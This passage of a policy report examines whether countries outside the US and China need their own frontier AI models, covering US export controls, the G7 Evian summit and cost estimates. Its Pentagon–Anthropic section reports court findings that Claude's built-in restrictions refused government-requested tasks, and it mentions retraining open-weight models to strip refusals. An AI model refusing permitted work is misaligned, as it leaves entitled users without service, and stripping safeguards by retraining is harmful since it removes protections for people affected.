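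Those limits also support the view that Washington was starting to license frontier models. On the day OpenAI announced its limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary approval system in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion later in the summer. On this view, the steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does, because the government sets the standard, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it. The evidence is good for June and July, when OpenAI waited for the administration's approval before its wide release. It is weaker for later releases because the government does not publish its decisions.

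Christakis mostly explains what officials wanted, while the Center for American Progress describes the power they ended up with, so both can be right. A foreign government planning its own AI policy should care more about the power, because a hospital in Lyon loses access to its model even if U.S. officials were thinking only of a safety problem in California.

### The rules now

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have ended, and no similar order is publicly known to be in force. Because "is informed" letters are confidential, outsiders might learn of a new one only when a company announces it or a service stops. The bureau has not published a general rule that treats remote use of a model as an export, but the June episode does not prevent it from sending another letter on that theory.

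Executive Order 14409 still governs releases. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but decided to keep it secret (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Foreign customers therefore cannot know which capabilities would trigger a restriction or how long one might last. The executive order gives allied governments no role and no right to a warning. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States still has neither a standard process for judging security risks in frontier models nor proportionate remedies for them. Bills in Congress would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

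The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it doesn't restrict downloads of Chinese ones. For foreign users, it mainly delays access to American models. Even if the government used its full 30 days and a preview as long as GPT-5.6's followed, the public release would come about six weeks late. That delay is much shorter than China's lag, so most foreign users would still do better to wait for the American model. Another sudden order with no end date would be harder to plan for.

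## The case for a frontier model of one's own, and the case against

The argument that a country outside the United States and China needs its own frontier model has three premises:

1. The best models give whoever has them a decisive economic or military advantage.
2. The foreign companies that supply these models, or their governments, may withdraw them.
3. No cheaper substitute, such as an open-weight model or a domestic one some months behind, preserves enough of the advantage.

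Leicht (2026) made roughly this argument in *The Moonshot* within days of the June order. Leicht thinks critics dispute only the premises, not the logic. But the argument also needs a fourth premise, that the country can build such a model and keep it running. Washington could withhold the chips as well.

### What the best models are worth

The premises are most convincing in cyber defence, where a lead of a few months matters. Project Glasswing showed that a frontier model can find thousands of serious flaws in its users' own code. As Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives*, attackers will have strong models too, because they can steal them, get around their safeguards or download open-weight ones. A frontier model gives a hospital network time to repair its software before criminals get an equally good free one.

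Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about this, and argues from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger working together. They can also benefit from a model they cannot use, because if an American company uses it to find and fix a flaw in a common operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. That doesn't help with software that only one ministry runs, so defenders still need access to a frontier model, but they do not need to own one.

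The evidence on productivity is more mixed. Leicht expects AI to make competition so close that small differences between models decide who wins, as in high-frequency trading, where firms pay heavily to be microseconds faster. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues more narrowly that frontier access could be decisive in markets where the winner takes most of the sales. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that even a permanent two-month lag could compound if companies with better models keep making the easiest discoveries first. That is a forecast, however, and few industries resemble high-frequency trading. Wired-Gov holds that models "near the front of the pack" are enough for most uses in manufacturing, health care and shipping.

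How much a country would lose by having only a weaker model depends on the industry. Chinese models perform unevenly, which suggests that a software exporter would suffer while a shipyard might be barely affected. The research group Forethought points out that most of what AI needs to be economically useful, which would include factories and skilled workers, is outside the United States. It concludes that most of the economic value from AI should arise there too, but only if those countries have access to frontier models.

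The case for a frontier model of one's own is weakest for public services. A tax office that answers questions about forms mainly needs a model that knows the local language and law, and a safe place to keep personal data. Song and colleagues recommend small or open-weight models adapted to national needs for such work. Leicht worries that AI-written filings and legal challenges will overwhelm governments whose own AI is weak. An older model can sort large numbers of letters, but a tax authority arguing against lawyers who use a much better model could be at a real disadvantage.

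The Austrian institute oiip, in *The Great AI Game*, rejects the third premise for every country except the United States and China. Those two are competing for global dominance, so being first matters to them. Other countries can get good enough AI without a frontier model of their own, because open-weight models keep catching up with the leaders. The institute adds that this holds "at least for now", which is a sensible caution because Chinese developers could stop publishing their models.

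### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces also worry that a developer can influence what its model will do for them. The best evidence comes from a dispute between an American company and its own government.

The US Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The department later sought to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern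 District of California (2026) noted that the label is for adversaries who may sabotage government systems, and that the government had never before applied it to a domestic company.

Hegseth had used two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She called the government's evidence "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin considered inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

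In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department thought the contract allowed, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority relied on the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and on a disagreement between the two sides over whether the contract ruled out its use in an overseas operation then under way. Besides these past refusals, the majority took seriously the prospect of models "shutting down unexpectedly" in the future and causing military operations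 to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

A supporter and a critic of the designation both see a problem with reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon and objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. A legal analysis in Lawfare argues that the designation exceeded the law, but accepts that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues". Anthropic replied in court that it cannot control its models after deployment, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If so, the company could not switch Claude off during a battle. But that does not answer the complaint about refusals, because a developer trains a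 model to refuse before delivering it.

A foreign defence ministry that uses an American model has the same problem, and Washington can also order the developer to stop serving it. Military dependence is therefore good evidence for the second premise. It is weaker evidence for the third, because other developers had accepted the Pentagon's terms when Anthropic refused them, so the Pentagon did not need to build its own frontier model.

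A middle power could also change suppliers, or run an open-weight model on its own machines and retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. But if the model was Chinese, a NATO member would have to worry about what the developer had trained into it. A domestic model some months behind the frontier would avoid that worry and could be good enough for translating documents or planning supplies. Wired-Gov makes an exception for certain military uses in which a model must be milliseconds faster than the enemy's. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to want a model under national control, but much of their work does not require a frontier model.

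### Carnegie's four scenarios

The premises may become more or less true as AI develops. In an October 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy and two colleagues sort possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap alternatives. The article defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large premium. The table below matches the other three scenarios to the remaining combinations based on their names. The advice for Chokepoint World is Carnegie's, and the advice in the other rows is inferred from the two variables.

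| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What a middle power should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the American AI industry needs, so that Washington hesitates to cut the country off |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Quickly reorganise businesses and public services around models that everyone can get |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Become a trusted buyer, and use the extra time to develop alternatives |
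| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buy or download cheap models and compete on using them well |

In Chokepoint World, American models pull far ahead and security agencies push to restrict the strongest ones. Allied governments might keep some access, but the public would have very little. All three premises could be true in this world, but Carnegie suggests that even then the best option for some middle powers may be a strong position in the supply chain.

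The two variables are not independent, as the article acknowledges. At the current pace, the models of a developer about seven months behind handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's models do. If task lengths doubled only once a year, they would handle tasks about two-thirds as long with the same lag. A steady lag therefore produces a larger premium when progress is fast.

The premium varies by task, so a country could now be close to Chokepoint World in its software industry and close to Transform or Die in its hospitals.

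A large premium does not always lead to restrictions. AI Frontiers points out that if a model's value comes from research and production, a great power has to spread the model through its economy, and ideally to its allies, to benefit from it.

Governments have to choose a policy before they know which scenario they are in. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier companies expect AI progress to continue at a pace that could bring superintelligence in three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. Carnegie advises governments to keep their options open and prepare for the most dangerous futures, but warns against waiting for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

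### The case for importing

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht accepts most of the first premise but still argues against building a frontier model. One reason is that the most ambitious middle-power projects aim to match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier, while American companies are already adding far more. Some governments hope instead for a new method that needs little compute. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because the large developers are also looking for new methods and can test more of them.

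Another reason not to back a national developer is political. A government that has spent a few hundred million on one may answer every warning by saying its programme is going well, and find out too late that it is not. It may also push companies and officials to use the developer's products even when foreign ones are better. Leicht jokes that French civil servants start every meeting with five minutes of logging into a home-grown video service that doesn't work, and then use the phone.

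Song and colleagues reach a similar position for the Tony Blair Institute. They count only 32 countries with AI data centres and think frontier-scale capability is neither feasible nor necessary for most states. They advise states to secure access to the best models, spread their use widely, and keep enough computing capacity at home for services such as health care and national security. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to use. For Europe, Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* adds that governments may have to force competition among AI providers, because otherwise a few American companies could take most of the profit.

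Importing has its own risks, which Leicht divides by severity:

- **Higher prices.** A supplier can raise prices or offer a worse model once customers depend on it. Buyers can protect themselves by making it easy to switch.
- **Rationing.** A supplier short of chips may give priority to its own training runs or to customers at home. Nobody can stockpile AI as they can oil, so buyers should draw on data centres in several countries, including some of their own.
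- **A cut-off.** Governments need secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker model to fall back on. Leicht suggests that European allies could share a developer such as Mistral for this purpose.

Leicht's essay calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would do lasting damage to the exporting country's credibility and its AI companies' business. The June order did much less damage to the American side, so a short cut-off harms Washington less than the essay implies. A contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the company had to obey the order. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI, but still considers access deals and mutual dependence the best available strategy.

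### The fast-follower dilemma

A fast follower is a developer that stays a fairly steady distance behind the frontier, as the leading Chinese companies do. It looks like a sensible compromise for a country that cannot afford a frontier developer. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that it fails in both of the situations a government might face:

1. Suppose Washington locks up the best models and those models are decisive. A follower's weaker model cannot replace them.
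2. Suppose Washington leaves access open. The country can import better models, and has no need for a domestic follower.

A lock would also make following harder, because developers cannot test or distil a model they never see. The leaders would meanwhile have better coding agents for building the next model. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that money is a problem even without a lock. If following costs a fixed share of what the leaders spend, while most of the revenue goes to the leaders, the follower's losses grow every year.

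The dilemma is convincing if access is permanently locked or permanently open, but the restrictions of June 2026 were short and partial. Older American models kept running, so a domestic fast follower would have been nearly useless to most customers at the time. It would have mattered far more if Washington had withdrawn every American model.

A follower also slightly weakens the bargaining position of American developers and lets a company or ministry train a model on data it would not send abroad. Leicht supports ordinary economic policies that encourage followers but thinks these everyday benefits do not justify a large national project.

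### When a reserve model is worth its cost

A reserve model is a weaker model that a country keeps ready in case it loses access to better ones. It pays for itself as insurance when:

p × L × s > C

Here *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of that loss the reserve would prevent, and *C* is the reserve's yearly cost. Leicht's dilemma covers the two extremes of this formula. If access stays open, *p* is close to zero, and if Washington permanently cuts off access to frontier models, *s* is close to zero because a weaker model cannot replace them. Between these extremes, a reserve can be a good investment.

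The numbers below are invented, for a country with an economy of €2 trillion a year.

| Cut-off | Yearly chance (p) | Loss (L) | Share prevented (s) | Yearly value of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest models only, three weeks | 25% | €0.2 billion | 10% | €5 million |
| All American models, three weeks | 5% | €4 billion | 50% | €100 million |
| All American models, one year | 1% | €60 billion | 40% | €240 million |

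Suppose the country downloads an open-weight model in advance and keeps enough computers to run it for hospitals, ministries and power companies. This reserve would cost €150 million a year and be worth a total of €345 million a year, more than twice its cost.

A domestic developer that keeps training new models is much harder to justify. Suppose it costs €1 billion a year after sales, and its models would prevent another 5 per cent of the loss in the two larger cut-offs. That improvement is worth only €40 million a year. Twenty-five such countries would have to share the cost equally to break even, so a joint European reserve makes more sense than a separate developer in each country. The developer would be worth more if China stopped publishing new models, because the downloaded model would then fall further behind each month. But even a domestic model good enough to prevent every loss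 in the table would be worth €850 million a year, still less than the developer would cost.

These results depend heavily on the least certain number, the chance of losing all American models for a year. Such a loss has never happened, but it accounts for about 70 per cent of the reserve's value. If its chance is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the total falls to €129 million and even the downloaded reserve costs more than it saves. The evidence for the 25 per cent in the first row is slightly better, since one such cut-off has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release. A cautious government might still pay more than the expected loss, as people do when they insure their homes.

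The same calculation gives a rough test of the case for a frontier model. If the chance of a year-long cut-off were 10 per cent, complete protection would be worth about €6.25 billion a year to this country, before counting any military benefit or income from sales. A group of similar countries could then justify a very large project. At 1 per cent, insurance alone would not be enough to justify one.

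## What the G7 discussed and agreed at Evian

The leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, with the European Union also taking part) met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. The summit opened three days after the order against Anthropic, so the other leaders had a chance to raise it with President Trump in person. The leaders asked their officials to look into the risks of frontier AI. They also discussed how allies might use the strongest American models, but adopted no text on that subject.

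Earlier G7 work on AI had mostly concerned how developers should behave rather than who may use their models. In 2023 the group began the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments concerned digital matters, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. But Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* found that the leaders had paid fairly little attention to the safety of frontier models.

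### The official texts

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements at Evian, which the French president listed at the end of the summit (Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). Their subjects include cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking. None is devoted to frontier AI, which gets part of one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. There the leaders make three requests:

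- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs. They should involve financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7's cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, should share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate".
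- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant bodies in existing G7 groups.

The leaders set no deadline for any of this and did not mention access to models. They did call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but in the statement's passage on energy. South Korea, Egypt and Kenya, which attended as guests, also supported the statement.

The emphasis on finance reflected concern about attacks on banks. Security experts feared that Anthropic's Mythos models could help criminals carry out such attacks, and no European bank had yet had access to one of the models, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. European officials therefore had to judge the danger of a model that their own banks could not try.

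Bitter, writing for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, concedes that digital matters accounted for a smaller share of the commitments at Evian than at Kananaskis, but thinks their substance more than compensated. That view is generous, because Bitter quotes a unanimous agreement on "common standards" for assessing AI models, and those words are not in the growth statement, where the leaders mainly asked officials to hold more discussions.

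### The lunch with the companies

On the last day, the leaders and their guests spent more than two hours at lunch with about a dozen technology executives. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the heads of Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI. According to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), this was only the second time business leaders had joined a formal session of a G7 summit, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011.

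Every G7 member had a company present, which Bitter takes as a sign that the other members do not want to depend on the United States. It was also a sign that they have few alternatives. Britain's company, Synthesia, makes AI video, and Germany's, Black Forest Labs, is best known for image models, so neither competes with Claude or GPT.

European leaders asked for access but did not emphasize the quarrel. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models", The National reported. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany wanted the technology to be available to all countries, but said Europe had to catch up.

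Macron was blunter, welcoming Washington's recognition that frontier models can be dangerous but calling its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government could cut off foreign customers' access at will. He added that France would invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

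Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney combined the two approaches. On his way to the summit, he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that the Anthropic episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). But at the lunch, he agreed that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI.

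Amodei and Hassabis proposed that coalition and wanted Washington and its allies to write shared rules and standards, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei's priorities included joint limits on chip exports to China and a common framework for controlling access to the most powerful models. Altman proposed an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do.

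The two proposals may have been close in practice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would lead the standards process and that standards could help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Under such an arrangement, allies might accept tests designed largely in Washington in exchange for more dependable access.

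Shared tests could have helped in June by letting an impartial laboratory check whether Fable 5 gave attackers any help that weaker models did not. But the US government could still withhold a model that passed every test, so standards would secure access only if the government also promised to respect the results.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral distrusted the whole approach, arguing that a country that owns and enforces the standards can make its companies impossible to challenge abroad. Mensch has a commercial interest in this view, just as the American executives have one in wanting a single set of rules for all their markets. Al Majalla adds that large companies can afford testing and audits more easily than small ones. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society help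 write the standards and that someone can enforce them.

Trump made no public commitments. He called the meeting "excellent", said his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine" and added that the United States was leading China. Two people in the room said he had talked there about an uncle who was an engineer at MIT and about the ceasefire with Iran, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Mensch told POLITICO that the suspension of Anthropic's models "wasn't addressed head-on" at the lunch.

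### Keeping China behind

China came up several times at the lunch, according to one participant's notes, partly because it has the electricity that large AI systems need. Macron said democracies had to keep authoritarian regimes from getting frontier models. Diplomatic sources told The National that anyone who wanted to stop China catching up should let trusted partners exchange innovations.

This gave the allies an argument that Trump might accept, but it can also justify tighter restrictions. Each additional partner is another place where someone could steal a model's weights or use its answers to train a Chinese model. But a European power company that cannot use Mythos 5 has more reason to download a Chinese model. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how well the partners protect their systems. Remote access also carries less risk than handing over the weights.

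### The "trusted partners" idea

The most specific proposal on access came up outside the formal sessions. Three diplomatic sources told Rose and colleagues that delegates had discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users. The delegates discussed this mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the ban, around the summit's opening dinner. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used the phrase "trusted partners" for organisations that could receive a model before the public.

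Trusted partners could be countries or companies. If France qualified as a country, Anthropic would again have to sort its users by nationality, which it could not do in June. If a French bank qualified, Anthropic could verify the bank and let it control its own staff's access. Approving companies would be quicker, but it would not help a French student or a small software firm. Commerce approved organisations in its first exemption on 26 June, but all of them were American.

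The diplomats spoke of American frontier models in general, but the ban covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The purpose they described, stronger cyber defence, fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5. Al Majalla reported that Macron wanted a Mythos model opened to Europe.

Washington would almost certainly decide who qualified, since only the US government can grant an exemption from an American export control. Al Majalla compares the idea to American policy on advanced chips, under which access depends on conditions that Washington sets. It expects a ranking of allies, with some getting broad access and others little.

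No government has published the terms of trusted status, so it is unclear whether a partner could lose it. Commerce could presumably end an exemption by letter, which is how it imposed the controls. Trusted status would make a cut-off less likely but not impossible, so a cautious government might still want a reserve model.

The idea became less urgent when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, though it still mattered to the foreign Glasswing partners waiting for Mythos 5. There is little sign that the Evian summit led him to lift them, since the first exemption had not helped the allies who asked for one.

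### What has happened since June

| Matter | At Evian | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to finance and jobs | The leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to discuss them | Ministers plan exercises but have given no date |
| Common standards for frontier models | Macron announced an agreed plan for a "platform" of democracies, outside the nine statements | Ministers have discussed closer coordination, and a separate Paris declaration promises a common framework |
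| International forum for testing | Altman proposed it | Canada has raised a similar body with other governments |
| US-led coalition | Amodei and Hassabis proposed it, and Carney was favourable | No public sign of one |
| Access for trusted partners | Delegates discussed it with Lutnick | No public sign of a G7 scheme |

The finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day, Japan's finance minister said they intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

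Macron had promised a ministers' meeting in September to finish the work on standards. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. That board cannot force its members to act. Its members include China, India and South Korea, so a new body with the same membership would extend well beyond the G7.

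The digital ministers met online on 20 October. France, as chair, issued a statement calling for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Four separate G7 groups already deal with AI security, across digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. One option the ministers considered was a high-level group to coordinate them. 春夏冬's detailed account of the statement mentions no scheme for access. A chair's statement is weaker than a joint declaration because it is the host's account of a meeting and does not bind the other members.

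In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cited the Evian meeting as part of the groundwork for a common framework to evaluate frontier models and manage their risks. Its supporters want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but this aim gives customers no right to access.

France's presidency ends at the end of 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027 by the usual rotation. The United States has given no public sign of its plans for frontier AI. It will set the agenda as host, so the other members will find it hard to make access a main topic if it objects. Britain intends to make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the larger G20, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

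### Why the G7 did not settle access

The G7 has no formal powers and exists mainly to coordinate policy, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). Its leaders adopt statements by consensus, so the United States could block any text on access. A majority vote would not have helped the other six either, because the models belong to American companies under American law. Even a unanimous promise would have been only a political commitment, and the US Commerce Department could still have sent another letter the next day.

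G7 members do tend to keep their political promises, however. The G7 Research Group finds that they have complied with 92 per cent of the AI commitments it has assessed since 2018, against 78 per cent for all subjects. For a category that includes both AI and quantum technology, Kirton puts compliance at 74 per cent, and American compliance at 76. Kirton's figures for the digital commitments made at Kananaskis are 91 per cent on average and 84 per cent for the United States.

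These scores are weaker evidence about access than they look, because governments tend to promise what they already intend to do, and most G7 commitments on AI are easy to keep. A promise to maintain allies' access during a security scare would be much harder to keep. The leaders made no such promise at Evian, so the group cannot score them on it.

Kirton was more hopeful on the eve of the lunch. He thought the executives could persuade Trump that the United States cannot protect its own networks or stay ahead of China without help from its allies. That is a good reason for Washington to share, but it can do so with one country at a time, without a G7 scheme. A joint position would have given the six more to bargain with than each has alone, but Macron criticised the ban openly while the European Commission avoided a fuss.

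Several countries with much to offer in AI are not G7 members. South Korea's companies lead in the memory that AI chips need, and its president attended the lunch as a guest. But when the digital ministers met in October, South Korea joined only the discussion of child safety, not the one on AI security. The Netherlands, home of ASML, takes part only through the European Union, and Taiwan does not take part. The president of the United Arab Emirates, which hosts a Stargate data centre, came to Evian, but for talks on Iran and the Gulf.

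China's absence matters more for common standards than for access to American models. Bitter thinks it leaves open whether the G7 can claim to speak for the world through its framework. Rules written without Chinese developers would not cover their open-weight models, which many countries would turn to if they were cut off from American ones. The G7 can talk to Beijing when it wants to, and six days before the lunch its members held a video conference with China on trade and other economic imbalances. It was the first meeting of that kind in more than 20 years.

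The leaders' growth statement contains no promise from the United States to warn the other members before cutting off a model. A smaller agreement of this kind might have been possible, because it would not have required the United States to share anything. A few days' notice would have given a hospital or a bank time to move to another system.

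## What it would cost to reach the frontier outside the United States and China

A coalition of democracies could build its own frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years, according to the most complete public estimate. Leicht made the estimate in *The Moonshot*, a June 2026 essay that also argues for such a project. The core members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. He expects some readers to treat the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is hopeless.

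### The estimate

Leicht gives a price for each part of the project. Together they come to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost, $ billion | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and secure buildings for them |
| Energy and grid | 13 | Electricity (3), power stations and grid connections (10) |
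| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and converted public supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Buying existing firms | 25 | The useful half of the sector, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Staff | 65 | Pay, and compensation for shares that recruits give up |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | American coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Compensation to voters and regions | 80 | Cheaper electricity, direct payments and money for places that host data centres |
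| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Leicht, who is not a specialist in chips or data centres, warns that his numbers "might be off by a lot", but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

The yearly cost of $125 billion would be about half a per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. Rich countries can borrow that much, and Leicht points out that they spent more on shielding their economies from Covid and high energy prices. But the EU would find it hard to borrow jointly. According to Brookings, changes to its long-term budget and revenue need every member's consent, repayment of its pandemic debt formally begins in 2028, and opponents would probably challenge a new joint loan in court. Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national instruments can now provide only tens of billions.

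Leicht wants governments to own the developer, much as European states once backed Airbus, and to sell some of their shares if it succeeds. If it fails, they could still rent out the data centres, although the chips would lose value within a few years.

### Checking the hardware bill

Chips and data centres make up nearly 60 per cent of the total. Dividing $275–300 billion by 3 million chips gives $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the building, cooling and networks.

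Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has a similar cost per chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its capital cost at $35.8 billion for about 440,000 Blackwell chips, or about $81,000 to buy and install each one. At that price, 3 million would cost $244 billion. Leicht's figure is 13 to 23 per cent higher because he adds a premium for inexperienced builders competing for scarce chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, 3 million chips like those in Colossus 2's first cluster would need 5.7 gigawatts and cost about $250 billion.

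Leicht expects the project's data centres to need 5 to 6 gigawatts in total, about the output of five or six typical nuclear power stations. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre now running by power is the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 uses slightly less power but has more computing capacity. With cooling and other losses, New Carlisle uses roughly 1.2 gigawatts, so the coalition would need four or five sites of that size. It might need more, because 3 million chips would use about 6.5 gigawatts before cooling if each used as much power as a chip at Colossus 2.

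The electricity bill is small by comparison. At the American industrial price and typical usage in Epoch AI's cost model, electricity for 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $2.6–3.1 billion a year. Leicht's $3 billion would pay for about one year at full capacity. That may be enough for a four-year project whose sites open late, but European power often costs more than American power.

The price per chip is sound, but the number of chips is much less certain. Leicht assumes the project needs about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would have few customers at first, so it would need fewer chips to serve them, but it might need to run more experiments to catch up. If half as many chips were enough, the total would fall to about $350–360 billion.

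Spending by two American developers suggests that a lower number is possible. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023 and now part of SpaceX, was a late entrant, as the proposed coalition would be. SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2025 (Futurum, *SpaceX S-1*) and another $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Morningstar, *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, 2026). Four years at that quarterly rate would cost $124 billion. Anthropic has internally projected cloud costs of about $80 billion through 2029, according to press reports cited in Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

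Neither figure is a safe budget for the coalition. Anthropic's projection looks out of date, since Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to rent one cluster. That deal is also a reason not to use xAI's spending as a guide. Spending on this scale gave xAI one of the world's largest computing sites, but its best customer there is a competitor with better models. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* treats the deal as a sign that xAI's data centres are worth more than its Grok models.

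The cost of training a single model, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, is an even poorer guide to the cost of reaching the frontier. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* cites Epoch AI data in which several models from the past year cost more than $100 million each to train. A $100 million training cost is less than a two-thousandth of Leicht's hardware bill, but it leaves out experiments and the compute for the AI agents that write a developer's code.

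The spending would continue after four years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs a large American cloud company about $8.5 billion a year, including replacing worn-out or outdated chips. At that rate, running 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $43–51 billion a year before salaries.

### How long it would take

Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch if things go well. Construction times make that optimistic. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from the week before *The Moonshot*, estimate how long a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes from project approval to its first working chips:

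| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

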